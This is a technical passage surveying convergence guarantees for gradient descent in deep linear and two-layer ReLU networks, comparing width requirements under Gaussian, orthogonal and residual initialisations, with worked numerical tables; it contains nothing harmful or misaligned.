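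The theorem places no condition on the data or the target beyond their effect on the required width. The inputs need not be whitened, and the target may have any rank. The number of training examples does not matter, because gradient descent depends on the data only through XXᵀ and YXᵀ. Since the gradient of the regression loss vanishes at Φ, YXᵀ equals ΦXXᵀ. Du and Hu can therefore replace the n inputs with r columns that have the same XXᵀ, and the desired outputs with Φ times those columns. This leaves every step unchanged and lowers the loss by the constant ℓ*.

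The theorem requires a width of 200·C·L for ten whitened inputs, ten outputs and an orthogonal target, the case in which a margin is so unlikely.

### Conditioning at the start

The eigenvalues of the preconditioner P depend on the singular values of products of weight matrices, so the proof has to show that randomly drawn weights make these singular values similar in size.

A single Gaussian matrix G with m rows and 10 columns illustrates why this takes width. A standard bound, which Xu and colleagues also use, places its singular values between about √m − √10 and √m + √10. The condition number of GᵀG is then about

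((√m + √10)/(√m − √10))².

This ratio is 34 for m = 20, 3.7 for m = 100 and 1.5 for m = 1,000. Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves it unchanged, so a larger initialisation scale cannot replace width here.

A product of several layers varies more than a single layer. Multiplying a fixed vector by a Gaussian matrix with m rows multiplies its squared length by a chi-squared variable with m degrees of freedom, which has mean m and standard deviation √(2m). These factors are independent across layers, so after q layers the logarithm of the squared length has a standard deviation of about √(2q/m). For ten layers, this is 0.45 at width 100 and 0.045 at width 10,000. Du and Hu prove that if m exceeds a constant times q, the q layers multiply the vector's length by a factor within 10 per cent of m^(q/2), except with a probability that decays exponentially in m/q.

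This bound covers one vector, but singular values depend on all directions. Du and Hu place a fine grid of points on the unit sphere, apply the bound to each one and extend it to the points in between. For the layers next to the output, the sphere has d dimensions and the grid has at most 300^d points. The failure probabilities add up over the grid, so m/L must exceed a constant times d. For the layers next to the input, the sphere has r dimensions and the grid must be finer by a factor of √κ, because an error that is small compared with σ_max(X) may be large compared with σ_min(X). This requires m to exceed a constant times L·r·log κ.

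At this width, every singular value of W(L)⋯W(i) lies between 0.8 and 1.2 times its typical size for each i > 1. The singular values of W(i)⋯W(1)X lie between 0.8·m^(i/2)·σ_min(X) and 1.2·m^(i/2)·σ_max(X).

Products that include neither the first nor the last layer are square, and their smallest singular values can be close to zero, but the proof needs only an upper bound for these products. A grid on the full m-dimensional sphere would have too many points, so Du and Hu split the m coordinates into blocks of size proportional to m/L and use a separate grid for each block. After adding up the blocks, the resulting bound allows these products to stretch a vector by up to order √L times the typical amount. The same √L appears in the analysis once the weights start to move.

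### Where κ³ comes from

The requirements at initialisation grow only with the logarithm of κ. The κ³ factor arises because slightly looser versions of the same bounds must hold at every later step.

Du and Hu first bound how far the weights travel. As long as the singular values stay within a quarter of their typical size, the gradient for any layer has norm at most 3σ_max(X)·√(ℓ/d), where ℓ is the current excess loss. If B is an upper bound on the initial loss, adding up these gradients over the whole of training shows that no layer ever moves farther than

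R = 24·√(B·d)·σ_max(X) / (L·σ_min(X)²)

from its start.

Du and Hu then bound how much this movement changes products of layers. After some training, each layer is its initial matrix plus a change of norm at most R. Expanding a product of layers gives the initial product plus terms in which changes replace some of the initial matrices. In a term with one change, a factor of R replaces a factor of about √m, and the products of square matrices around it can contribute another factor of √L. There are at most L such terms, so together they change the product by a relative amount of order L^(3/2)·R/√m. Terms with several changes contribute higher powers of this quantity. To keep the total relative change below five per cent, m must exceed a constant times L³R².

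Near the input the tolerance is tighter. The product W(i)⋯W(1)X must keep its smallest singular value, which is proportional to σ_min(X), while the bound on the change is proportional to σ_max(X). The permitted relative change is therefore smaller by a factor of √κ, and since width enters as √m, the requirement becomes

m > C·L³R²κ.

The rest is substitution. The initial loss B is at most a constant times r·σ_max(X)²·max{1, log(r/δ)/d, σ_max(Φ)²}. For a target of bounded size and up to the logarithm, this makes R proportional to κ√(rd)/L, so

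L³R²κ ∝ L³·(κ²rd/L²)·κ = L·r·d·κ³.

Two powers of κ come from R², where R is the distance the weights might travel when strong data directions make the first gradients large and weak directions make training long. The remaining power is needed to protect the weakest data direction from changes in the weights. The same calculation makes the width linear in the depth L, because each layer has to move only 1/L as far, which reduces L³ to L.

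The table gives the widths, divided by C, for three layers with r = d = 10 and σ_max(Φ) = 1. The last column gives the maximum number of steps needed to reduce the excess loss by a factor of one million at the largest permitted step size.

| κ | Width for the start | Width for the whole of training | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 600 | 160 |
| 10 | 69 | 600,000 | 1,650 |
| 100 | 138 | 600,000,000 | 16,600 |

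The constant is large as well. The 24 in R and the five per cent tolerance alone contribute a factor of (24/0.05)² = 230,400, which turns the 600 in the first row into more than 100 million units. The theorem is informative about how the width scales, but the widths it requires are far larger than those of any practical network.

### The same axis as the 2018 theorem

Arora and colleagues analyse networks without a factor in front. In such a network, Du and Hu's weights correspond to the scale

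s = (m^(L−1)·d)^(−1/(2L)).

Their step size η becomes ηs² for the rescaled weights s·W(j). One factor of s comes from the chain rule, since the gradient with respect to W(j) is s times the gradient with respect to s·W(j). The other comes from converting the change in W(j) into a change in s·W(j).

The formula for s is equivalent to s²m = (m/d)^(1/L). Widening the layers makes each weight smaller but increases s²m, the typical squared singular value of a tall Gaussian layer. When Xu and colleagues describe Du and Hu's initialisation as large, they are referring to these singular values.

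For two layers, s = (m·d)^(−1/4), so s²m = √(m/d). Both layers have scale s, and the imbalance is W(2)ᵀW(2) − W(1)W(1)ᵀ. The first term has d nonzero eigenvalues and the second has one for each input dimension, all near √(m/d) if the layer is wide. The corresponding eigenvectors span two random low-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space, which are nearly perpendicular. The imbalance therefore has d eigenvalues near +√(m/d), one near −√(m/d) for each input dimension, and zeros elsewhere. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024) use the same approximation in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* for two-layer Gaussian networks of any scale, where the imbalance is about s²m times the difference of two perpendicular projections.

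The next table shows the numbers for one output and ten inputs.

| Width m | Scale s | s²m | Nonzero eigenvalues of W(1)W(1)ᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 10 | 4.7 to 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 94 to 106 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 994 to 1,006 |

As the layers get wider, their eigenvalues become closer to each other in relative terms, which improves the conditioning, but the imbalance between the layers grows in absolute terms.

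For m = 10,000 and a target of norm 1, the imbalance has one eigenvalue near 100 and ten near −100, so its norm is about 330. The 2018 theorem requires an imbalance of at most c²/2048 for this target, which is at most 1/2048 because the margin c cannot exceed 1. The actual imbalance is nearly 700,000 times too large. The starting end-to-end matrix usually has no positive margin either. Its ten entries each have variance 1, and it lies within distance 1 of the target in only about one draw in 10,000.

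No two-layer network can satisfy both theorems. Du and Hu's width condition implies that √(m/d) is at least √(2Cr)·σ_max(Φ), which is larger than the norm of Φ, whereas the 2018 theorem permits an imbalance of at most 1/2048 of that norm. In deeper networks, the layers between the first and the last are square, and the imbalance between neighbours has norm about √(2m)·(m/d)^(1/L). With three layers, m = 10,000 and one output, this is about 3,000. Du and Hu's theorem thus covers weights far from the near-balance that the 2018 theorem requires, and widening the layers increases the imbalance.

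### The lazy regime

The large width puts training in the lazy regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define lazy training by comparing a network with its linearisation, the first-order expansion of its output in the weights around their starting values. Training is lazy if gradient descent on the network and gradient descent on the linearisation follow nearly the same path until training stops. For the squared loss they show that this happens when

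‖f − y‖·‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is much smaller than 1. Here f is the network's starting output on the training data, y is the desired output, and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. The ratio compares how far the output has to move with how far it can move before its derivative changes noticeably.

For a two-layer linear network with one output and data whitened so that XXᵀ is the identity, ‖Df‖² is the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioner, about 2s²m, and ‖D²f‖ is 1. The ratio is then ‖W − Φ‖/(2s²m), or about 0.17, 0.017 and 0.0017 for the three widths in the table above. At width 10,000, reducing the scale from 0.1 to 0.01 and 0.001 raises the ratio from 0.017 to 0.5 and 50, and the linearisation no longer describes training.

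Chizat and colleagues attribute laziness to scale more than to width. They show that multiplying the output of almost any smooth model by a large enough factor makes training lazy, if the output starts near zero. But with independent Gaussian weights, increasing the scale also increases the starting output. For one output and d₀ inputs, the starting end-to-end matrix has norm of about s²√(m·d₀), so the ratio cannot fall much below ½√(d₀/m) however large s is. With independent weights, only a wider layer lowers this limit. In some of their experiments, Chizat and colleagues remove the limit by pairing each hidden unit with another that has the same input weights and the opposite output weight, which makes the starting output exactly zero.

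In the lazy regime, a wide two-layer linear network on whitened data follows

dW/dt ≈ −2s²m·(W − Φ).

This is gradient flow for plain linear regression with the speed multiplied by 2s²m. Convergence is easy to prove because the preconditioner stays close to a fixed multiple of the identity. Tu and colleagues give a more detailed criterion, in which a two-layer network behaves lazily along singular directions of the end-to-end matrix whose singular value is below s²m, and like a balanced network along the others. In Du and Hu's setting s²m is √(m/d), and the factor 1 + σ_max(Φ)² in their width condition makes m large enough that √(m/d) exceeds every singular value of the target, so the whole network stays lazy throughout training.

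*Position* (2025) reports a related effect in square two-layer linear networks whose imbalance is a multiple of the identity. Training sped up as the weights grew only when the imbalance was small. A large imbalance made the dynamics nearly linear, with only one layer learning. In wide Gaussian layers, the imbalance instead has large eigenvalues of both signs, so both layers contribute about equally to the change in the output.

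### The cost of laziness

A common objection to such theorems is that the training they describe learns little. The linearisation of a nonlinear network is a linear model on features that the random initial weights fix, so a lazy network does not learn new features. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) notes that some functions can be learned outside the lazy regime but not within it.

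Chizat and colleagues tested the objection on CIFAR-10 image classification. They trained two widened convolutional networks in the usual way, then again with the output multiplied by 10⁷ to force laziness. Test accuracy fell from 89.7 to 61.7 per cent for one architecture and from 91.0 to 56.7 per cent for the other. Linear methods with fixed features, either hand-designed or random, had reached 82 to 84 per cent on the same task. The lazy networks also had low training accuracies, of 61 and 55 per cent, which Chizat and colleagues traced in a related experiment to a badly conditioned linearisation. Conditioning therefore also matters for practical networks in the lazy regime, where a linear convergence rate can still be very slow.

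The effect depends on how the scale changes with the width. In another experiment, Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a network with three hidden units. The test error grew with the width when they scaled the output by 1/√m, but stayed close to zero when they scaled it by 1/m. In this report's notation, the factor 1/m corresponds to s proportional to 1/√m, which keeps s²m constant as the width grows. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes the same dependence in networks of finite width, with a smaller output scale promoting feature learning and a larger one making training nearly linear.

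The objection is narrower for linear networks. If XXᵀ is invertible, only one linear map minimises the loss, so a lazy network and any other network that reaches the minimum compute the same function. Tu and colleagues still conclude that laziness has no advantage in linear networks, because it reproduces a linear model with more parameters. The learned functions can differ in two cases.

The first is early stopping. Tu and colleagues consider a low-rank matrix hidden in noise. A lazy network moves along a nearly straight line from its starting map to the noisy matrix, so it fits the noise as fast as the signal and is never close to the clean matrix. With a smaller s²m, the large singular values cross the threshold, speed up and converge first. In an example with a rank-five clean matrix, the test error was lowest in the short period after the five large singular values had converged and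 before the others had.

The second is data that do not span the input space. Gradient descent then never changes how the first layer acts on the missing directions, and in the lazy regime the later layers hardly change either, so random output in those directions survives training. Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, quantify this for networks that reconstruct signals from a smaller number of measurements. They adapt Du and Hu's proof to gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. For signals with 200 entries that lie in a five-dimensional subspace, and 100 noisy measurements, their bounds put the error at no less than about 11 times the noise level without weight decay, and at about 2 times with it, up to constants and terms that vanish with good training. The network trained without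 weight decay still fits its training data, as Du and Hu's theorem guarantees, but it amplifies noise.

### How much of the width is necessary

Du and Hu leave open whether the width L·r·κ³·d is tight for randomly initialised gradient descent to reach a global minimum in polynomial time. For comparison, they cite Shamir's result that gradient descent slows exponentially with depth at width one, but this does not show how the required width depends on r, d or κ.

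Several parts of the bound look loose. The rank r appears because Du and Hu bound ‖X‖² by r·σ_max(X)². One can replace r with the stable rank, ‖X‖²/σ_max(X)², though this leaves a milder starting requirement of order L·r·log κ. If one of ten data directions has 100 times the variance of each of the other nine, then r = 10 but the stable rank is only 1.09. Laus and colleagues state their width condition in this form, as d times the stable rank times a polynomial in the depth and the condition number.

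The factor of κ used to control the weakest data direction also seems avoidable. The smallest singular value of W(i)⋯W(1)X is at least σ_min(X) times the smallest singular value of W(i)⋯W(1) on the span of the data. So it is enough to bound how the weights act on that span, which does not depend on κ. Laus and colleagues bound the starting weights in this way. If the rest of the proof stays the same, the required width would grow with κ² instead of κ³.

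The other two powers come from R, which bounds how far each layer moves. In the lazy regime, one can estimate this movement directly. Errors along strong data directions start large but shrink quickly, while errors along weak directions start small and shrink slowly. These effects cancel, so each layer moves by about √(d(r + ‖Φ‖²))/L in Du and Hu's units, whatever κ is. R is larger because it combines the largest errors with the slowest correction.

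Even with κ = 1, R is considerably larger than the actual movement. For two layers, one output, ten whitened inputs and a target of norm 1, each layer moves by about 1.7, while R is about 28. Keeping a movement of 28 within five per cent of √m takes a width of about 320,000, but a movement of 1.7 is already well within that limit at a width of 10,000. The estimate of 1.7 assumes that training is lazy, which is part of what a proof has to establish, so it does not replace the theorem, but it suggests that most of the required width comes from crude bounds on the movement.

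An experiment by Laus and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained linear networks of width 512 with 256 outputs on perfectly conditioned data of rank up to 32, with slight weight decay. The training error fell at the same rate for every rank. At rank 32, the number of outputs times the stable rank is 8,192, which is sixteen times the width they used, before including any constant or factor for depth.

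Zhang and Peyré recently showed that, for two-layer networks with Gaussian weights, a width proportional to one of the network's outer dimensions, plus a logarithmic term for the failure probability, is enough for global linear convergence. Their initialisation keeps s²m fixed as the layer widens, so it is smaller than Du and Hu's, and their proof does not need the weights to stay near their initial values. The product r·d in Du and Hu's condition is therefore unnecessary for two-layer networks at that scale.

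## What depth demands: Gaussian and orthogonal weights compared

Du and Hu's width condition grows with L, r, d and κ³. Much of this growth comes from crude bounds, but the factor of L does not, because gradient descent from independent Gaussian weights at the usual scale provably stalls in networks much deeper than they are wide. Orthogonal weights and some residual initialisations avoid this.

### One unit per layer

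Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied networks in which every weight matrix is a single number, so the network multiplies its input by p = w(1)w(2)⋯w(L). Xavier initialisation, the usual random start, keeps the mean squared output the same at any depth by giving the weights variance 1/m (s = 1/√m), which is 1 here because m = 1.

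Shamir proved that, for losses such as (p + 1)², with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω(L)), gradient descent from this start needs at least exp(Ω(L)) steps to come within a fixed constant of the minimum. Here Ω(L) means at least a positive constant times L. The bound holds even for fixed step sizes as large as exp(cL), for some constant c > 0.

The cause is that a few enormous values of p keep its mean square at 1 while its typical size shrinks with depth. A Gaussian with variance 1 has a mean absolute value of 0.798, so the mean of |p| is 0.798^L. For 50 layers, this is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and |p| exceeds 1 in at most one draw in 80,000. The geometric mean, which is closer to a typical draw, is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

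The derivative of ½(p + 1)² with respect to one weight is p + 1 times the product of the other weights. With 50 layers, the derivative is typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. At a step size of 0.1, moving a typical weight by 0.01 would take about 3 × 10¹² steps if the derivative stayed the same.

The main technical difficulty is ruling out that the gradient grows after the weights move a short distance. With high probability, every weight has size at least e^(−CL) for some constant C, while every product of L − 1 weights has size at most e^(−2CL). To double such a product, the weights must move a distance of at least log 2·e^(−CL)/√(L−1). Until then, the gradient is at most of order √L·e^(−2CL), so even with steps of size e^(CL/2), gradient descent needs about e^(CL/2)/L iterations to cover that distance.

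This is close to the number of steps actually needed. For the squared loss with a negative target, Shamir also proved an upper bound of exp(Õ(L))·max{1, log(1/ε)} steps, where Õ hides logarithmic factors, provided the step size is small enough and the starting weights are not too close to each other in size.

### Width and the spread of products

Wider layers reduce the problem because each layer averages over more random numbers. The table shows the length of a unit vector after 100 Gaussian layers with s = 1/√m. The mean squared length is 1 in every row. The last column is the factor by which the length typically differs from its geometric mean, in either direction (one standard deviation of the length's logarithm).

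| Width m | Mean length | Geometric mean | Typical factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 67,000 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.25 |

The mean length is about e^(−L/(4m)), so it depends on the ratio of depth L to width m. For untrained networks, *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives explicit bounds on how far the output distribution of a Gaussian network, including a linear one, is from a Gaussian when L and m both grow and L/m tends to zero.

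*Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks* (Hu, Xiao and Pennington, 2020) turns this into a lower bound on training time. Suppose no layer dimension, including the input and output, exceeds order L^(1−γ), for some constant γ with 0 < γ ≤ 1. Then, for large enough L, gradient descent with any step size up to exp(cL^γ) keeps the loss between 0.4‖Y‖² and 0.6‖Y‖² for the first exp(Ω(L^γ)) steps, with probability at least 0.9. A network that outputs zero has loss 0.5‖Y‖², so during these steps the trained network does little better than that. This lower bound is exponential in L when the width is bounded (γ = 1), as in Shamir's theorem, and exponential in √L when the width is of order √L (γ = 1/2).

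The theorem assumes that some linear map fits the data exactly and that ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖ stay of constant size. Each layer may have its own scale, provided that the expected squared output grows at most polynomially in L and no layer's width times its variance shrinks faster than polynomially.

The proof follows the one for scalars. One Gaussian layer of width m, scaled to preserve the mean squared length of a fixed vector, multiplies the vector's length by a random factor with mean at most 1 − 0.1/m. Over L/10 layers of width L^(1−γ), the mean length falls to e^(−Ω(L^γ)). Hu and colleagues extend this from one vector to all vectors with grids on small blocks of coordinates, as Du and Hu did for the opposite purpose. This shows that every product of at least L/10 consecutive layers is exponentially small.

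The gradient for layer j contains the product of the layers above it and the product of those below. One of these products always spans many layers, so every gradient is exponentially small. This remains true as long as no layer has moved farther than e^(−0.6c₁L^γ) relative to its scale, where c₁ is a constant. Gradients in that region are at most e^(−0.9c₁L^γ), so even with a step size of e^(0.2c₁L^γ), gradient descent needs at least e^(0.1c₁L^γ) steps to leave it.

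Multiplying every weight in a narrow Gaussian network by the same number can bring the geometric mean in the table back to 1, but it does not change the last column or the relative sizes of different directions. In a long Gaussian product, the ratio of the largest to the second-largest squared singular value grows by a factor of about e^(1/m) per layer. A network with two inputs and two outputs therefore starts with a preconditioner whose condition number is roughly e^(L/m) at any scale, which is about 22,000 for 1,000 layers of width 100. This calculation covers only the start of training, so it is weaker than the theorem, but it suggests that using a scale outside the theorem's limit is not an easy remedy.

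### Orthogonal weights

If an m × m matrix W satisfies WᵀW = mI, then ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = m‖v‖², so W multiplies the length of every vector by √m. A product of q such matrices multiplies every length by m^(q/2), so its singular values are all equal for any q. Hu and colleagues draw each square layer uniformly at random from these matrices. The first layer satisfies W(1)ᵀW(1) = mI and the last satisfies W(L)W(L)ᵀ = mI, so every partial product that leaves out the first or the last layer also has equal singular values.

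The entries of these matrices have a root mean square of 1, the same as Du and Hu's Gaussian entries. Hu and colleagues also put the same factor 1/√(m^(L−1)·d) in front of the network, so the two initialisations have the same scale and differ only in how the entries depend on each other. With orthogonal weights, the preconditioner starts at exactly L/d times XᵀX for each output, so its initial condition number is exactly κ at any depth. Only the full product, which first widens the signal and then narrows it to d outputs, still depends on the random draw.

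Write r̃ for the stable rank of the inputs, ‖X‖²/σ_max(X)². The theorem requires a width of

m ≥ C·r̃κ²·(d(1 + σ_max(Φ)²) + log(r/δ)) and m ≥ d₀,

where d₀ is the number of inputs, δ the failure probability and C an unspecified constant. For step sizes up to d/(2Lσ_max(X)²), the excess loss then shrinks at every step by a factor of at most

1 − ηL·σ_min(X)²/(2d),

where σ_min(X) is again the smallest nonzero singular value. At the largest step size this is 1 − 1/(4κ), so a millionfold reduction takes at most 49 steps when κ = 1. For ten whitened inputs, ten outputs, an orthogonal target and δ = 0.01, the width condition is about 270·C, whether the network has three layers or three thousand.

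Du and Hu's proof allows products of square Gaussian matrices to stretch a vector by √L times the typical amount, so the width must exceed a constant times L³R², where R bounds the distance each layer moves. Orthogonal products have no such excess, so L²R² is enough. Since R is proportional to 1/L, the required width for orthogonal weights does not depend on depth. The orthogonal proof also bounds the weights separately from the data, which removes one power of κ compared with Du and Hu and is why it requires m ≥ d₀.

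Training remains in the lazy regime. The condition on m keeps all partial products within ten per cent of their starting size. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because perfect conditioning at the start does not guarantee convergence. For example, with one unit per layer, an orthogonal weight is 1 or −1, so every product has size 1. If the product is 1 and the target is −1, gradient flow shrinks the product towards zero, as it did from the balanced start (0.01, −0.01). Shamir notes that gradient descent with small steps can fail in the same way.

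### The experiments and the remaining gap

Hu and colleagues trained linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700 on one synthetic dataset, once from Gaussian and once from orthogonal weights, and compared the losses after 1,258 and 10,000 steps. The minimum width at which networks trained grew in proportion to depth with Gaussian weights, but was roughly the same at all depths with orthogonal weights.

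The dataset had 16 inputs of 1,024 dimensions and ten outputs. The orthogonal theorem requires the width to be at least the input dimension, but every width on this grid is smaller. The input dimension is also too large for the lower bound to apply. The pattern therefore holds somewhat beyond the conditions of both theorems.

The lower bound and Du and Hu's theorem nearly settle the dependence on depth for Gaussian weights. Width L^0.99 is too little for large L, while a constant times L·log L is enough if the data and the target stay fixed. The results leave open what happens at widths in between, such as a constant times L, and how large the constant must be. The lower bound is asymptotic, so it does not determine how wide a three-layer network has to be.

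There is no comparable evidence that κ³ is necessary. The lower bound does not vary κ, and the 16 Gaussian inputs in the experiment have a κ of about 1.7, too close to 1 to show any effect. There is also no comparable evidence that the factors r and d are necessary. Du and Hu asked whether their whole width condition is tight, and the lower bound answers that question only for L.

Two calculations suggest that orthogonal weights also have an advantage over Gaussian weights in nonlinear networks, though neither is a convergence guarantee. *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2026) derives the corrections to infinite-width behaviour as a power series in 1/m. For activation functions with a vanishing fixed point, these corrections stabilise at large depth if the weights are orthogonal, but not if they are independent Gaussians. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*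 (2026) finds that orthogonal weights give very deep networks a better-conditioned Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs.

### Residual networks and the zero-asymmetric start

A linear residual layer adds its output to its input, so it multiplies by I + U instead of W. Starting U at zero makes every layer the identity, which is orthogonal and perfectly conditioned. But gradient descent from this start can fail for targets with negative eigenvalues, as the counterexample of Arora and colleagues shows.

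In *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks*, Wu, Wang and Ma (2019) start every layer at the identity except the last, which starts at zero. With this zero-asymmetric initialisation, gradient flow on whitened data reduces the loss at least as fast as e^(−2t), for any target and any depth. The hidden layers only need to be as wide as the input.

The proof is short and uses the conservation of the imbalance. All adjacent pairs start balanced except the last, whose imbalance is −I. This gives W(L−1)W(L−1)ᵀ = I + W(L)ᵀW(L) throughout training. Substituting layer by layer, as in the 2018 proof, yields

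B(L)B(L)ᵀ = (I + W(L)ᵀW(L))^(L−1),

where B(L) is the product of all layers below the last. Every eigenvalue of the right-hand side is at least 1. The gradient for the last layer is (W − Φ)B(L)ᵀ, so its squared norm is at least ‖W − Φ‖², twice the loss. This layer alone makes the loss fall at a relative rate of at least 2.

For two scalar weights, this is the starting point (1, 0). Gradient descent also converges fast from there because the weights are imbalanced, although the point meets neither condition of the 2018 theorem.

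Gradient descent with finite steps loses some of this. Wu and colleagues prove that it reaches error ε in O(L³ log(1/ε)) steps, because nearly conserving the imbalance requires a step size of order 1/L³. For ten layers and a target of norm 1, the largest permitted step is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, and reducing the error a millionfold takes up to 7 million steps. In experiments with tuned step sizes, the number of steps grew only like √L for the target −I and like L for random Gaussian targets. The theorem therefore removes the need for width to grow with depth, but its bound on the number of steps grows with depth instead. The actual growth seems much slower than L³.

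*On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets* (Zou, Long and Gu, 2020) removes the depth from both the width condition and the step count. The network has fixed first and last layers drawn from Gaussians, and the weights of all the residual layers between them start at zero. When the outputs are comparable in size to the inputs, a width of order r·d·κ²·log(n/δ), and at least of order d₀ + d, is enough for convergence in O(κ log(1/ε)) steps. In the proof, each residual matrix has norm at most 0.5/L throughout training, so any number of residual layers together stretch a vector by at most a factor of √e.

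They also describe an initialisation that needs a width of only d₀ + d. The fixed first layer copies the inputs into d₀ hidden units, and the fixed last layer reads d other units and multiplies them by α. The network's initial output is then exactly zero, so increasing α does not increase the initial loss, and a large enough α makes the guarantee hold at this width. Scale can therefore replace width here, which it cannot do with independent Gaussian weights. However, the step size must be smaller, and the residual layers barely move during training.

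Zou and colleagues tested these initialisations on ten-dimensional data with a target close to −I. With ten residual layers, gradient descent got stuck at widths 40 and 200 when the input and output layers were plain identity layers, but converged when they were random or modified identity layers. Residual networks trained about equally well at all depths tested, up to 20 layers at width 40 and 100 layers at width 200. Standard Gaussian networks trained more slowly as depth increased.

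### How much noise a residual network tolerates

Practitioners usually start residual layers at small random values. Shamir tested two sizes of Gaussian noise around the identity on 25 × 25 matrices with the target −I, using 50 runs for each depth from two to eight. The number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth when the entries had variance 1/(25L)², but not when they had the larger variance 1/(25L). In one dimension the product must pass through zero to change sign, but in several dimensions it can go around zero, and larger noise may make this more likely.

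Xavier initialisation also slowed exponentially in this experiment, although the layers were wider than the networks were deep. The lower bound of Hu and colleagues does not explain this slowdown. A more likely cause is that products of square Gaussian matrices have some very small singular values, which slow learning in the directions where the target requires a change of sign. Shamir reports that such slowdowns were not particularly common with other objectives.

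Even with the larger noise, the initialisation is unreliable. Wu and colleagues used it to train six-layer networks on the same kind of target, and only two of five runs escaped the saddle region in the steps allowed. Runs from the zero-asymmetric initialisation never approached a saddle.

Noise with variance 1/(mL) also limits how much the lengths of vectors vary. Each layer changes the logarithm of a vector's length by a random amount of size about 1/√(mL), so over L layers the spread is about 1/√m. For m = 100 this is ten per cent at any depth, whereas 100 plain Gaussian layers of that width spread lengths by a factor of two.

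This scaling allows a meaningful limit of infinite depth. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) describes how wide linear networks train on large random datasets, and obtains such a limit for residual networks whose branches carry a factor of 1/√L. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) uses the same factor, keeps the first and last layers fixed, and proves that the training dynamics are the same whether width or depth goes to infinity first. Neither result gives the width required for a network of a given depth.

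*Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves that, for finite networks with a single output, gradient flow converges from Gaussian residual weights without overparameterisation. The theorem mainly requires that the starting loss is not too large, which is a condition on the target.

*Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analyses plain Gaussian networks of fixed depth whose width grows in proportion to the input dimension, and finds that extra layers can improve how training time scales. In that setting L/m tends to zero, so the lengths in the table stay close to 1 and the lower bounds do not apply.

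General theorems for nonlinear networks still give much weaker guarantees as depth grows. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) gives a rate of O(1/T^(1/L)) after T steps for a network with L layers, with constants that are polynomial in the width and exponential in L. Ignoring constants, reducing the bound tenfold for a ten-layer network takes 10¹⁰ times as many steps. Whether this rate is tight is an open question.

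## ReLU networks: Du and colleagues (2019) and the exchange of scale for width

A ReLU hidden unit outputs zero for inputs on one side of a hyperplane. When its weights change, the hyperplane moves, and the unit can switch on or off for a training input. The preconditioner then jumps, whereas in a linear network it varies smoothly with the weights. A proof that the preconditioner stays near its starting value therefore has to limit how many units switch.

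### The two-layer theorem

Du and colleagues study the network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a(r)·max(w(r)·x, 0),

where the sum runs over the m hidden units, or neurons. The entries of each weight vector w(r) are independent standard Gaussians, and each output weight a(r) is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Gradient descent trains the first layer and leaves the output weights alone. Moving the factor 1/√m into these constant output weights gives an ordinary network with output weights ±1/√m and a first layer of initialisation scale s = 1. The n training inputs have length 1, the labels are bounded, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors.

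Let u be the vector of the n predictions and y the vector of labels. Under gradient flow,

du/dt = H(y − u),

where the entry H(i, j) is x(i)·x(j) times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. This Gram matrix is the preconditioner with the data included. As the width grows, the starting H approaches a fixed matrix H∞ with entries

x(i)·x(j)·(π − θ)/(2π),

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. Its smallest eigenvalue is λ₀, which is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

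For a failure probability δ, the theorem requires

m ≥ C·n⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³)  and  η ≤ C′·λ₀/n²,

where C and C′ are unspecified constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every step then multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2, so reaching error ε takes of order (n²/λ₀²)·log(1/ε) steps. The width does not depend on ε, unlike in an earlier analysis by Li and Liang, where it had to grow polynomially with 1/ε. Du and colleagues also prove a version for gradient flow on both layers, at the cost of a logarithmic factor in the width.

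Du and colleagues tested their analysis on 1,000 random points from a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, with Gaussian labels and 100 steps of gradient descent. Wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched, and the largest distance any neuron moved was smaller. For such data λ₀ is about ¼, so the formula gives a width of roughly 2.6 × 10²⁰, excluding the constant and the factor 1/δ³.

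### What λ₀ has in common with the data condition number

In a wide linear network with one output, the matrix that corresponds to H starts close to a multiple of XᵀX. The ReLU multiplies each entry of XᵀX by the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. This probability is ½ for identical inputs and falls to zero for opposite ones. Both κ and 1/λ₀ are therefore large when two inputs are so similar that the network can hardly change one prediction without changing the other. The table compares κ and 1/λ₀ for two inputs of length 1.

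| Angle between the inputs (radians) | κ, from XᵀX | Condition number of H∞ | λ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 6.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 400 | 54 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 620 | 0.0016 |

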